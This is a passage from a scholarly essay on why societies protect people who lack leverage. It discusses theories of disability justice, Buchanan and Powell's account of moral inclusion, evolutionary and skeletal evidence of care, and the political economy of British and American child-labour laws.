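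Much therefore depends on what the parties to the contract know and want. Richardson (2006), in *Rawlsian social-contract theory and the severely disabled*, sets up the initial choice in three ways, each covering people with every level of disability, and arrives at three different sets of principles. One set is very close to what Nussbaum recommends without relying on a contract.

Real legislators, unlike the parties in Rawls's original position, know their own abilities and circumstances. A legislator who votes as if he might have been born with a profound disability must already believe that he ought to ignore what he knows about himself. If he votes that way because of this belief, the cause belongs under W in the accounting rule, even if his reasoning resembles buying insurance.

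### A stake in trust

Silvers and Francis offer a reason that might move this legislator even if he is selfish. In *Justice through trust*, they adopt the philosopher Annette Baier's view that to trust someone is to accept his power over something you care about, confident that he will not use it to do harm. Their example is Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but whoever helps first must rely on a neighbour whose own corn is already harvested, so without trust neither helps. For a few weeks, the farmer who goes first is in a position much like the one many disabled people are always in.

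Someone deciding whether to risk trusting a neighbour would like to know how that neighbour treats people who can't hit back, since fair dealing with the strong may be mere prudence. Silvers and Francis suggest that there is no better way to gain faith in others than to see them keep commitments to people who can neither reward nor punish them. They point out that we would avoid doing business with a man who whips his starving, fallen carthorse. Everyone who might one day depend on others therefore has a stake in how people treat their current dependants.

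Silvers and Francis hold that disabled people take an active part in this trust. Bargaining takes strategy and something to offer, but even babies can trust, and so can almost everyone with a severe cognitive impairment. Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has profound intellectual disabilities, trusts people and withdraws her trust when they don't deserve it. Silvers and Francis presume that only people in states such as deep coma cannot trust at all.

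Silvers and Francis's main practical example is the American sheltered workshop, where blind people made brooms for much less than ordinary workers earned. Jacobus tenBroek, the founder of the National Federation of the Blind, called for the abolition of these workshops and pointed out that Congress had not extended the minimum wage to their workers. Silvers and Francis think the system destroyed disabled people's confidence in the labour market and made employers less willing to honour commitments to them. This is plausible, but it shows a loss of trust among the people who were badly treated. For allies to have a real stake in how the weak are treated, sighted workers must also have trusted their employers less because of what happened to the blind.

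The evidence for this wider effect is thin. Silvers and Francis cite research, summarised by the law professor Dan Kahan, in which people contribute to a common good when they see others contributing and hold back when they feel that others are taking advantage of them. These people are reacting to how others treat them and the common good, not to how others treat someone weaker. Cruelty to the weak also mainly alarms people who can imagine themselves in the victim's place. Merchants in the Atlantic slave trade, for example, gave one another long credit and do not seem to have worried that a man who chained Africans would cheat a fellow merchant.

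### Protection for another person's sake

A critic can say that protection based on allies' interests treats disabled people like a parked car, which we avoid scratching because of its owner. For this sort of reason, Nussbaum insists that justice needs concern for others, and she doubts that self-interest would reliably produce the same results as sympathy. Such protection may also fail in practice, because allies who want something for themselves may find another way to get it. For example, a government that needs skilled workers can recruit adults from abroad instead of educating children at home.

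The best defence of the appeal to trust is that kindness reassures onlookers only if it is sincere. If my neighbour is gentle with his disabled brother only while I am watching, I learn nothing about how he will treat me when I am helpless. I want a neighbour who cares about his brother for his brother's sake. Silvers and Francis likewise expect people who build trust to act increasingly from concern for others, and observe that a child's trust alone is often enough to bind an adult to the child's welfare. A selfish public can thus have good reason to encourage unselfishness. But the neighbour's motive then belongs under W, so this defence treats allied interest as a support for moral concern rather than a substitute for it.

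Defenders of *Minimal mutual advantage* can answer differently. Someone in the original position who provides for severely disabled people may turn out to be one of them, so she is not using them for anyone else's benefit. This is a good justification for providing for disabled people, but it gives no reason to expect voters to do the same, since they already know their own circumstances.

### How to recognise protection through allies

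If allies are decisive, protection should be weakest for people who have no family, no value as future workers and little resemblance to the powerful. The most useful comparisons are between people with the same needs, such as two men with equally severe brain damage, one injured in a factory at thirty and the other at birth. Neither can disrupt or contribute anything, so on the leverage account both should fare badly, and on the subject-centred account both should fare about equally well. If the insurance motive affects protection, the factory worker should do better, because legislators and voters could still suffer an accident like his. A profoundly disabled child with parents should likewise do better than one in an orphanage, and among orphans the state should spend most on those it expects to work.

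Weak people may also gain protection by resembling the powerful, though resemblance is harder to measure. Samuel Johnson was blind in one eye and deaf in one ear, had spasms, and was sometimes too depressed to leave his bed. Silvers and Francis report that his contemporaries regarded him as a brilliant man with some oddities and treated such infirmities as an ordinary part of life. A duke might have the same infirmities, and could imagine that more easily than becoming a man who had never learned to speak.

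If the trust motive is at work, people should behave better where others can see them. Cruelty on a locked ward outside town, for example, doesn't reduce anyone's trust until a journalist gets in and reports it.

None of these gaps would settle the matter alone. People also sympathise more with those who seem familiar, so sincere but biased concern could produce the same pattern as self-interest. And people without relatives have nobody to report abuse, so even a country that cared about them might fail to protect them because it didn't know. The public's response once newspapers report the abuse, including what it will pay for, is more revealing.

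## The view that people came to value the weak for their own sake

When newspapers report cruelty on a locked ward and the public pays to end it, few of those paying have a relative there or expect to become patients themselves. On the subject-centred account, they pay because they think the patients matter. This account can explain the history of protection only if it also explains how so many people came to think so.

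### Justice without repayment

The philosopher Allen Buchanan drew the contrast behind this account in a 1990 article, "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice". If justice is reciprocity, as in Gauthier's theory, only people who can contribute to cooperation have claims of justice. A healthy carpenter has such claims on both views. If he has a stroke and will never work again, he loses them under reciprocity but keeps the same standing on the subject-centred view.

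Buchanan has also argued that who counts as a contributor depends on what people decide to do together. If a family chooses to play bridge, the five-year-old can't join in, but she can if they choose a simpler game. A rule that gives claims only to contributors can't settle which game would be fair, because nobody knows who the contributors are until the family has chosen.

Subject-centred justice protects people with profound intellectual disabilities only if it rests on a feature they have. Rawls wrote in 1963 that justice is owed to those who are capable of a sense of justice, whether or not they can retaliate or benefit anyone. This subject-centred standard leaves out the same people as Gauthier's. Some theorists base human rights on the capacity to respond to reasons, which also leaves them out. A standard based on the capacity to suffer includes nearly everyone, but it also includes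 mice, and most people think a disabled child has a higher standing than a mouse.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that people have dignity as needy animals and don't have to earn it by being productive. She lists ten capabilities, including health, play and attachment to other people, and says a just society brings every citizen up to a minimum level of each. If someone can't reach the minimum even with help, society should bring her as close as it can and let a guardian act for her where she falls short. Critics such as McMahan ask why belonging to the human species should entitle anyone to more than her own capacities would.

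Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha is one of Nussbaum's main examples, bases a person's standing on a relationship. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she points out that everyone is some mother's child and survived only because somebody did the work of caring for them. Philosophers who picture society as an agreement among independent adults leave out infants and the people who look after them. Kittay keeps a kind of indirect reciprocity, in which a mother cares for a child who may never repay her, and the rest of society owes the mother the support she needs to provide that care. An orphan whom nobody now loves is still some mother's child, so Kittay's argument also covers people without living allies.

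These are arguments about what we owe one another, and legislators could have protected disabled people without believing any of them.

### The inclusivist anomaly

Buchanan and the philosopher Russell Powell later applied the contrast to the history of morality. On the usual evolutionary account, morality arose because it helped members of a group cooperate and so outcompete other groups. We would then expect it to cover group members who can help or do harm, and hardly anyone else. Buchanan and Powell argue that many people's morality today covers far more than that, and call the mismatch the "inclusivist anomaly".

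This change in values has four parts. The first concerns the treatment of animals. Many people now think that cruelty wrongs the animal itself, and many countries have banned blood sports, restricted experiments and imposed costly rules on slaughterhouses. The second is the widespread belief that moral rules must apply to everyone alike, so that race or sex alone can't make an act permissible for one person and wrong for another. Buchanan and Powell cite research that found near-universal support in the United States for racial equality as a principle, although prejudice remains common. The third is the culture of human rights, which gives all people claims against their own governments regardless of local law. The fourth is the belief that people who can neither threaten nor contribute still have full moral standing.

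This last belief is the hardest for the leverage account to explain. Racial minorities and foreigners can rebel, trade and often vote. Governments also have selfish reasons to respect human rights, because loans, alliances and trade agreements sometimes depend on their record. Animals have no more leverage than a person with a profound disability, but animal welfare laws leave most of the meat industry in business. A disabled person, by contrast, may need expensive support for sixty years. Animals are a clearer test of the ally account, though, because they have no relatives who can vote.

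Buchanan and Powell add evidence from private giving. In a worldwide survey from 2013, nearly half of people had recently helped a stranger. Much of that help may have been as easy as giving directions, so it is weak evidence of what people would do if helping required a real sacrifice.

They conclude that the best explanation for these changes is that large numbers of people have stopped basing moral worth on strategic capacities. They argue that such large changes in law and spending would be inexplicable if only a small minority had done so. But they argue mainly against the idea that protection serves the strategic interests of the powerful. This does not rule out the possibility that parents, trade unions and people insuring themselves against accidents might support spending on disability for reasons of their own.

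### Could inclusion pay for itself?

If inclusive societies do better than others, inclusion would spread by making groups stronger, and protection for the weak would no longer be an anomaly. Buchanan and Powell attribute a view of this kind to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher argues that the function of ethics is to remedy "altruism failures", cases where people fail to respond to what others want and conflict follows. Buchanan and Powell take him to mean that moral progress solves these conflicts to both sides' benefit. They point to his warning that great inequality can't last now that technology gives the poor new means of violent retaliation.

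On this reading, rights for very young children or severely disabled people would not count as moral progress, since excluding them does not harm the powerful. Buchanan and Powell also think the view is factually wrong. Neglecting the world's poorest people today mostly harms them, and rich countries do not seem to suffer much from it. Exploitation may sometimes lead to terrorism, but the connection is too uncertain to explain a worldwide change in morals. Animals are another difficulty. Kitcher suggests that domestication made animals part of a larger cooperative society, but farmers still profit from treating them badly.

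Kitcher could point out in his defence that ignoring a disabled child's wants is a failure of altruism even if the child can't retaliate and even if correcting it wouldn't benefit both sides. But if he drops the requirement of mutual benefit, he can no longer explain the spread of such altruism by what the powerful gain from it.

Including the weak might also benefit people by improving how others see them. A peacock that thrives despite the handicap of its tail must be strong, which is why peahens prefer it. Lavish kindness might likewise show that someone has resources to spare. To support this explanation, one would have to show that kindness to the weak attracts mates, that this benefit outweighs the resources given up, and that this is how such kindness became common. Buchanan and Powell find these claims too implausible to take seriously.

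But they dismiss only the sexual version. People might also be kind to the weak to show that they would make trustworthy friends or business partners, which is close to the stake in trust that Silvers and Francis describe. This is more plausible and probably explains some public charity, but it explains laws less well. A man who votes in a secret ballot for higher taxes to pay for disability care sends no signal to anyone. The explanation also assumes that onlookers admire people who are kind to the weak, which is part of what needs explaining.

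Inclusive morality might instead be a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons. Children who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim rarely married each other, apparently because an instinct against incest misfired. Similarly, television pictures of suffering strangers might set off an empathy that evolved for neighbours. Buchanan and Powell reply that empathy is unreliable even at close range, since neighbours with machetes killed many victims of the Rwandan genocide. They add that humans had the capacities for empathy, norms and consistent reasoning for tens of thousands of years before inclusive morality became common, so something else must have changed.

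### Threat, security and the price of inclusion

*Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016) sets out Buchanan and Powell's view of what changed, which they developed further in their book. They compare hostility to outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea does better without it where there are no predators. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders similarly develops when people grow up among signs that other groups are dangerous, and is weaker when those signs are absent.

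Early humans would have faced three conditions that made outsiders dangerous. Food was scarce enough that sharing it was risky. Groups had no markets or courts through which to deal with each other peacefully. Strangers could carry diseases to which the group had no resistance, or live off its work without keeping its rules. But a group that was always hostile would have missed chances to trade, marry out and make alliances, so selection favoured people who could adjust how hostile they were. Buchanan and Powell say that hostility to outsiders varies by degree rather than being simply on or off.

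What people believe also affects how much they value the welfare of the weak. Buchanan and Powell argue that a false alarm has the same effect as a real danger, and that politicians can raise one deliberately. They think evolution made us quick to believe in threats because mistaking an enemy for a friend could be fatal, while the opposite mistake only meant a missed opportunity. Suppose that protecting a group costs 8, that the group has no leverage or allies, and that the public gives the group's welfare a weight W of 10. If a scare lowers W to 6, the group loses its protection even though nobody has become poorer.

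Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Buchanan and Powell use the term more loosely for inclusive morality, which they think depends on prosperity and safety. Prosperity matters partly because of simple arithmetic. Twenty foragers who each need one basket of food a day must gather more than twenty baskets to feed anyone who can't forage.

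| | Poor band | Rich band |
|---|---|---|
| Baskets gathered by each forager | 1.05 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 60 |
| Left after the foragers have eaten | 1 | 40 |
| Left after also feeding one person who can't work | 0 | 39 |
| The same, if the total falls by 5% | −1.05 | 36 |

In the poor band, a slightly bad day means that either the foragers or the person who can't work goes hungry. The rich band can easily feed her too. Security also has a psychological effect, because people who feel safe are more willing to question the rules they grew up with. Buchanan and Powell think the material and psychological effects reinforce each other, since exclusion also causes conflict and poverty, which lead to more exclusion.

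The historical evidence fits the subject-centred account reasonably well. Concern for slaves and animals spread widely only after productivity began to rise quickly in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Racism and hostility to foreigners tend to increase in deep recessions, and outbreaks of deadly disease lead to harsh policies towards immigrants, even in countries far from the outbreak. But a richer society could also afford to buy off more rebels and satisfy more anxious parents, so the timing alone does not favour this account over its rivals.

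Experiments provide more direct evidence. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people from many societies divide money with a stranger. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject an offer, leaving both players with nothing. People from societies with developed markets tended to offer fairer shares. This game is a poor guide to how people treat the powerless, because being able to reject an offer gives the stranger some leverage. The researchers found a similar pattern when the stranger had to take whatever he was given. That is better evidence, though the stranger was still the kind of adult one might trade with.

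Nearly all of this concerns foreigners and minorities, whereas a disabled child is born into the group. Buchanan and Powell recognise that people can also see members of their own society as dangerous outsiders. Eugenicists, for example, described people with supposedly hereditary defects as a source of infection and as parasites who consumed without contributing. The theory can explain why people might turn on disabled members of their own society. It less easily explains why people would pay to support disabled members, because feeling safe from them is not in itself a reason to help them.

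### Does the theory explain enough?

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, argues that Buchanan and Powell have conceded most of the argument to those they call evoconservatives, who hold that evolved human nature sets narrow limits to moral inclusion. If people become inclusive only when they are rich and safe, inclusion fails in poor and violent places, where minorities need it most. Peaceful, prosperous cities encourage liberal attitudes, for instance, but people can build such cities only after they have settled the worst of their conflicts.

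Buchanan and Powell's theory gives them a partial reply. Vaccines, better harvests and trade all make people more secure, and a government can want them for selfish reasons. Security can therefore improve first, and concern for the weak can follow. Sauer agrees that there are ways out of the circle, but he would rather not rely on changing how people feel. He points out that disgust keeps people excluded at least as much as a lack of sympathy does, and that societies have often overcome disgust, as they did with vaccination. He also wants institutions that protect people however their neighbours feel about them.

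A clerk who pays out a disability pension may dislike the claimant, but he pays because it is his job. Buchanan and Powell agree that institutions can get people to act unselfishly when sympathy is lacking. If so, the public has to care about disabled people when parliament creates the pension and when somebody proposes to abolish it, but the pension can survive a good deal of public indifference in the years between.

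The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who have argued for improving people's moral dispositions by biomedical means, object on more basic grounds. They accept the theory as far as it goes, but deny that it explains inclusion in the full sense that Buchanan and Powell intend. They even think it rules such inclusion out, because Buchanan and Powell believe that human altruism is fundamentally parochial. Buchanan and Powell give this objection some support when they acknowledge in their book that early groups who felt safe from their neighbours would still have dealt with them out of self-interest. Safety alone may lead people to include only those they can trade with, which would leave out someone with a profound disability who has nothing to trade.

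Buchanan and Powell explain the move from tolerance to full inclusion through what they call "open-ended normativity", the human capacity to examine moral rules, decide that their scope is arbitrary and change one's behaviour, even when this leaves one worse off. Darwin similarly thought that once people sympathised with fellow citizens they had never met, only "an artificial barrier" stopped them from sympathising with everyone. Buchanan and Powell say he was on the right track but explained only how wider sympathy was possible, not why some societies developed it and others didn't.

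The same complaint applies to appealing to open-ended normativity alone. Buchanan and Powell do better when they describe how reformers used it. British abolitionists sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw what they saw, and gave clergymen ready-made sermons. They also arranged speaking tours on which formerly enslaved people showed audiences that they could reason as well as anyone. Pictures of suffering could also help people in an asylum. The speaking tours could not help someone who has never spoken, and might even have harmed her by treating reason as the test of standing. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, call the book arguably the most persuasive naturalistic theory of moral progress so far. Even if they are right, it may explain the end of slavery better than the care of people with profound disabilities.

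### Care for those who cannot repay

Part of the difficulty may come from where the account begins. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, objects that the standard account of moral evolution, which Buchanan and Powell modify but largely accept, is about men learning to cooperate to hunt and fight better, and leaves women almost entirely out. She also thinks Buchanan and Powell are too quick to treat hostility to outsiders as innate. More generally, she argues that the evidence about early human minds is so thin that several accounts fit it, and that scholars' assumptions influence which one they choose.

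One passage in Buchanan and Powell's book supports her. They write that women, confined for most of history to bearing and raising children, lacked the strategic capacities that prevailing evolutionary views treat as the basis of full moral status. But a group whose women stopped raising children would die out within a lifetime. An account that doesn't count this work as a contribution leaves out the most common kind of care for people who can't repay it. Concern for the helpless looks much less like an anomaly if one starts with childcare instead of warfare.

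The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how natural selection can favour such care among relatives. It favours helping when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the relative, both measured in surviving offspring. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that they share a given gene by descent. (These letters have no connection with the capitals in the accounting rule.) Suppose that looking after an infant for several years will cost a girl one of the children she would have had later, and will let the infant grow up to have four. If the infant is her full brother, r is a half, so r × b is 2 and selection favours helping. If he is her first cousin, r is an eighth and r × b only 0.5, so it does not.

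If the infant will never have children, b is zero and the rule doesn't favor helping him, however close the relationship. But selection works on general tendencies, which only have to do well on average. Suppose that one infant brother in twenty will never have children. Helping all twenty gives a net gain of 18, which is 2 for each of the other nineteen minus 1 for each of the twenty. Girls who could always identify the twentieth and leave him out would gain 19. If they also abandoned one healthy brother by mistake, their gain would fall to 18. Unless they were very good judges, they would do as well or better by loving every brother they had. Eriksson's suggestion about sharing among foragers rests on the same reasoning.

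Hamilton's rule describes why a tendency spreads, and has no bearing on whether the feeling is sincere. The girl loves her brother without knowing anything about relatedness. By the accounting rule, her love still belongs under A because it is for one particular child.

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that our ancestors could not have raised such slow-growing children unless many people helped. A human child consumes about thirteen million calories before it can feed itself, far more than a mother could gather alone. Chimpanzee mothers rarely let anyone else hold a newborn, whereas mothers in many foraging societies let others hold theirs soon after birth. Infants who could win over several carers were more likely to survive, and Hrdy thinks this made humans unusually attentive to what others feel. If she is right, people were responding to helpless children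 who were not their own long before there were written laws.

Some of these helpers still benefited, because many were relatives and a mother can repay a favour even if her baby can't. Hrdy's earlier book, *Mother Nature* (1999), shows that mothers with little support have often abandoned newborns. Care within families may therefore depend on security too.

Skeletons provide some evidence that care went beyond healthy infants. In *The child who lived* (2024), Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues described part of the skull of a Neanderthal child from Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. Scans showed a combination of inner-ear malformations that they knew only from people with Down syndrome. The child must have had poor hearing and attacks of dizziness, and would have struggled to keep its balance, but lived to be at least six. The researchers argue that the mother could hardly have managed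 alone while keeping up with a mobile group, so others must have helped. They also think the case is more informative than those of injured adults, whose carers might have been repaying old favours or hoping for new ones.

The diagnosis rests on a single bone, with no DNA to confirm it, and people with Down syndrome vary greatly in how much help they need. The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler had warned in 1991 against inferring compassion from such finds, because surviving with an impairment does not prove that a person was unproductive or was treated kindly. Chimpanzees can provide some of the same care. Researchers in Tanzania watched a mother look after a severely disabled infant for almost two years, with help from the infant's sister.

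The best skeletal evidence comes from people who could not have lived without constant help. Lorna Tilley and Marc Oxenham described a young man buried about 4,000 years ago at Man Bac in northern Vietnam. A spinal disease had paralysed his legs and left him with little use of his arms, yet he lived for about ten more years. Somebody must have fed him, washed him and turned him to prevent sores.

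Even so, we can't tell from his bones whether those who nursed him acted out of love, duty or fear of his ghost, or who else they would have cared for. They might have let a stranger's child starve.

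## Whether child-labour laws served children or adults

Child-labour laws are better evidence of motive than skeletons are, because we know who campaigned for them, who opposed them and roughly what each side stood to gain. Children did very little of the campaigning. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle notes that factory managers liked to hire them partly because they were obedient and unlikely to form unions. So adults must have won these laws for them, either out of concern for children or to protect their own wages.

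Before the nineteenth century hardly anyone wanted child-labour laws. Most children worked, and according to Doepke and Zilibotti's *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005), adults worried far more about idle children than working ones, because they thought idle children would turn to crime. As late as 1900, opponents of a child-labour bill in Georgia argued that idleness was the real danger to a child, and the legislature rejected the bill.

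### Britain, from the apprentices to compulsory schooling

The early cotton mills needed fast rivers and often stood where few people lived. When Samuel Greg built Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire in 1784, the nearby village had only about 400 people, so he brought in children from parish workhouses. He housed, fed and clothed them but paid them nothing. By one estimate that Tuttle reports, such apprentices made up a third of the workers in country mills at the time. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) connects the practice to parishes wanting to spend less on poor relief. A parish that sent an orphan to a distant mill no longer had to feed him, so the people legally responsible for him had a reason not to ask how he was getting on.

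These apprentices, who had almost no allies, were the first factory children Parliament protected. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 limited them to twelve hours' work a day, phased out night shifts and required some schooling and a new suit of clothes each year. Its sponsor, Sir Robert Peel, the father of the later prime minister, was a mill owner with many apprentices, and he later said that their poor condition had struck him when he visited. He may well have been sincere, but there were also self-interested reasons to support the act. An outbreak of fever at a mill near Manchester in 1784 had alarmed local doctors and magistrates, and fever could spread from a mill to the people living around it. An owner who wanted to treat apprentices better also had reason to want a law that imposed the same expense on his competitors.

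Enforcement was poor. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint two unpaid visitors to inspect the mills, one of them a clergyman, but many never did. Orphans had no parents to complain for them. Most of the act's rules covered only apprentices, so it went out of date quickly once steam engines let owners build in towns and hire children who lived at home. A law that imposed so little on mill owners could pass without much concern for children, but it is hard to explain without some concern, since fear of fever gave nobody a reason to teach apprentices to read.

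In 1819 Parliament barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited older ones to twelve hours a day, but it appointed no inspectors. The campaign that led to the Factory Act of 1833 included Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land steward, and the politicians Michael Sadler and Lord Ashley, none of whom competed with children for wages. The mill workers who marched with them wanted to protect their wages from child competitors and to win a ten-hour day for themselves. Spinners needed children beside them to mend broken threads, so a ten-hour limit for children would have shortened the spinners' day too.

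According to a biography of Oastler cited in Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), the campaigners selected and coached the witnesses for the parliamentary inquiry that Sadler chaired. Even Friedrich Engels, a critic of the mill owners, thought its report was biased. The owners obtained a second inquiry, and the resulting act gave young children shorter hours than the campaigners had asked for but gave adults nothing. It kept children under nine out of most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and created paid inspectors. Owners could still employ children in relays, one group after another, and keep adults at work as long as before, so the act was not written to suit the adult workers.

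Employers' interests did affect the act. The silk industry, which had a larger proportion of children in its workforce than any other textile industry, was exempt from most of the rules. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that owners of large steam-powered mills gained from the act because it hurt their water-powered rivals more. Nardinelli's figures fit this, since the proportion of children in water-powered mills in 1835 was at least 1.5 times that in steam-powered mills.

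In 1842 a royal commission published drawings of half-naked children dragging coal through tunnels, and within months Parliament banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground. Coal owners in the House of Lords had forced the age limit for boys down from thirteen, and Nardinelli calls the law far less restrictive for children than the Factory Acts. Between 1851 and 1861 the number of boys under fifteen in mining rose from 37,300 to 45,100.

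An act of 1844 allowed children aged eight to twelve to work up to six and a half hours a day in textile mills if they also spent three hours at school. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 shortened the working day for women and young people. Parliament extended the rules to other industries in the 1860s and 1870s and made schooling compulsory in 1880. The authorities then prosecuted nearly 100,000 truancy cases a year, making truancy the second most common offence after drunkenness.

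Doepke and Zilibotti credit humanitarian organisations with much of the pressure for the first laws, and trade unions with most of the pressure for those after 1850. The unions had interests of their own. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, describes how mule spinners, the best-paid workers below the supervisors, feared that the children who helped them would grow up to compete for their jobs. In 1829 John Doherty, secretary of the Manchester spinners, proposed that only spinners' sons and brothers should learn to spin. This would have protected the spinners' jobs without removing any children from the mills. Union leaders also did not always have their members' support. To the leaders' embarrassment, the most stubborn defenders of child labour in Lancashire were working-class people.

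### The United States and the long road to a federal law

Massachusetts passed the first American restriction in 1837, barring manufacturers from employing children under fifteen who had not attended school for at least three months in the previous year. Whaples's *Child Labor in the United States* (2005) describes the laws before 1880 as generally weak, with little provision for enforcement. Reformers such as Florence Kelley and Felix Adler then organised the campaign better. By 1900, 24 states had a minimum age for factory work, usually about fourteen in the Northeast and upper Midwest, while most of the South had none. Seventeen more states had adopted one by 1910.

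Most of the leading reformers did not work in factories, so child labour did not threaten their wages. Kelley, a former chief factory inspector of Illinois, also wanted public pensions for widows so that their children could stay at school, though taxpayers like her would have paid for the pensions. The National Child Labor Committee, which reformers founded in 1904, sent the photographer Lewis Hine into mills and mines so that people who would never visit these places could see the children working there.

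Southern cotton mill owners resisted hardest, because cheap labour was their main advantage over northern competitors. According to NCpedia's *Child Labor*, some southern business leaders accused the reformers of sabotaging the region's economic recovery. Northern mills that already obeyed a state age limit would indeed gain if the South had to adopt one, but two of the committee's most prominent members, Alexander McKelway and Edgar Gardner Murphy, were southerners. Many mill workers with large families also opposed the laws, because they would lose their children's wages.

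In 1916 Congress barred factories that employed children under fourteen, and mines that employed children under sixteen, from shipping their goods across state lines. Roland Dagenhart, who worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, with two of his sons, sued to stop the law, and southern mill owners organised the case. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918. Six years later one of the sons, Reuben, told a reporter that the children of his state would have been better off if the law had survived. Congress also taxed companies that used child labour, but the court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress passed a constitutional amendment on child labour in 1924, but too few states ratified it.

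The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 finally barred most full-time work by children under sixteen, though it largely exempted farm work. It also set a national minimum wage, which Whaples says made most children too expensive to employ. Unions had an interest in the act because millions of adults were out of work. Employers had less reason to resist than in 1916, because few still relied on children. The courts upheld the act, and it remains the basis of federal child-labour law, although several states have recently weakened their own rules.

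### Workers who compete with their own children

Doepke and Zilibotti's model explains why workers were so divided over child-labour laws. Unskilled adults compete with children for jobs, so they earn more when fewer children work. But if their own children stop working, the family loses those wages. Whaples reports that in American families with working children in 1917–19, the children earned an average of 23% of the family's income.

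Suppose an unskilled adult earns 10, each working child earns 2, and a ban on child labour would raise the adult wage to 13.

| Family with one adult earner | Income before the ban | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children at school | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| One working child | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Two working children | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| Four working children | 18 | 13 | −5 |

A ban on child labour means that working parents no longer compete with other people's children, but they lose their own children's earnings. A father with one child in the mill gains overall, while a father with two loses. Families whose children are already at school gain the most because they have no child's earnings to lose.

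Whether most workers gain from a ban on child labour depends on how the working children are spread among families. In *A Static Version of "The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation"* (2007), Doepke and Zilibotti show that if every unskilled family has the same number of children at work, a ban makes all of them poorer. Suppose each family has four working children, each of whom does a fifth of an adult's work. If skilled and unskilled labour each receive half of what the economy produces, a ban raises the unskilled wage by 34%, but the families' incomes fall by 25% because they lose the children's earnings. If 60% of the families send their children to school instead, a ban raises the wage by only 15%, but these families keep the whole increase, and they are the majority. Support for a ban therefore grows as child labour becomes less common.

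In the full model, young couples choose between a large family with working children and a small one with children at school, and they cannot reverse the choice later. If skilled wages rise relative to unskilled wages, more young couples choose the small family, while older parents still depend on their children's earnings. In a group of a hundred unskilled workers where seventy have at least two children at work, a ban would lose by 70 votes to 30 at the wages in the table. If in each decade ten of the seventy die and ten young parents with small families replace them, the ban passes by 60 to 40 after thirty years, without anyone changing their mind about what childhood should be like.

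This fits the order of events in Britain fairly well. The gap between skilled and unskilled wages widened sharply in the early nineteenth century, and birth rates began to fall around 1820, before the first effective factory law. In 1860, the eight American states that would set a minimum working age of fourteen before 1900 had a slightly higher birth rate than the fourteen states that waited until after 1910. By 1890 their rate was lower, at 25 births per thousand people compared with 30.

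The model also explains why countries with similar incomes can have different laws for a long time. Once a ban is in force, parents have fewer children. If it were lifted, they would gain little from putting their own children to work and would lose from competing with other people's. Doepke and Zilibotti checked this against data from 125 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that countries with higher birth rates had more child labour, even after allowing for income and the size of the farm sector. But this is only a correlation, and poor schools might cause both high birth rates and child labour.

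The model has two weaknesses as an account of who won the British laws. It assumes that a majority of adults decides, but few factory workers could vote in 1833. Doepke and Zilibotti treat the vote as a stand-in for other kinds of pressure, such as strikes, which is more convincing for the 1870s than for 1833. The model also predicts that skilled workers will oppose a ban on child labour, because unskilled children make skilled labour more valuable. Yet the highly skilled mule spinners were prominent in the campaigns for shorter hours.

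### When employers or parents would welcome a ban

Employers as a group can gain from a better-educated workforce even if none would pay for it alone. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued that factory owners had a growing interest in public schooling for the poor as industry came to need more skill. Doepke and Zilibotti extend the argument to child-labour bans, which also push children into school. In their simulations, the owners' income falls just after a ban because they lose some workers, then recovers as educated children grow up. If technology strongly favours skilled labour, the owners soon do better than they would have without the ban. If it favours skill less, they end up worse off, because smaller families eventually mean fewer workers.

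Doepke and Zilibotti find little evidence that factory owners campaigned for child-labour laws. But an owner who expects to lose little from a law will spend less on fighting it, so reformers may win with no more support than before.

Parents may want a ban too. In a model that Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van published in 1998, parents dislike sending their children to work and do it only when the family could not live otherwise. Suppose that wages are those in the table and a family needs 12 to live. While most children work, the adult wage is 10 and every family needs a child's earnings. If no children worked, the wage would be 13 and no family would need them. A father who takes only his own child out of the mill still earns 10, but a ban takes all the children out at once and raises his wage to 13. Even a father of two, whose family's income falls from 14 to 13, prefers the ban because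 the family can now live without his children's earnings. For the same reason, nobody has a reason to break the law afterwards. But if the ban raised the wage only to 11, every family would have less than the 12 it needs.

The historical record gives this model limited support. Many mill managers said in an 1833 government survey that poor parents had pressed them to take children under twelve, though the managers had a motive to blame the parents. Parents and employers in the United States often lied to inspectors about children's ages. Either the laws did not raise adult wages enough for those families, or the parents minded child labour less than Basu and Van assume.

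### Did the laws reduce child labour?

Economic historians have argued for decades about whether child labour was disappearing regardless of the laws. If it was, the laws cost employers little and are weaker evidence of anyone's concern or power.

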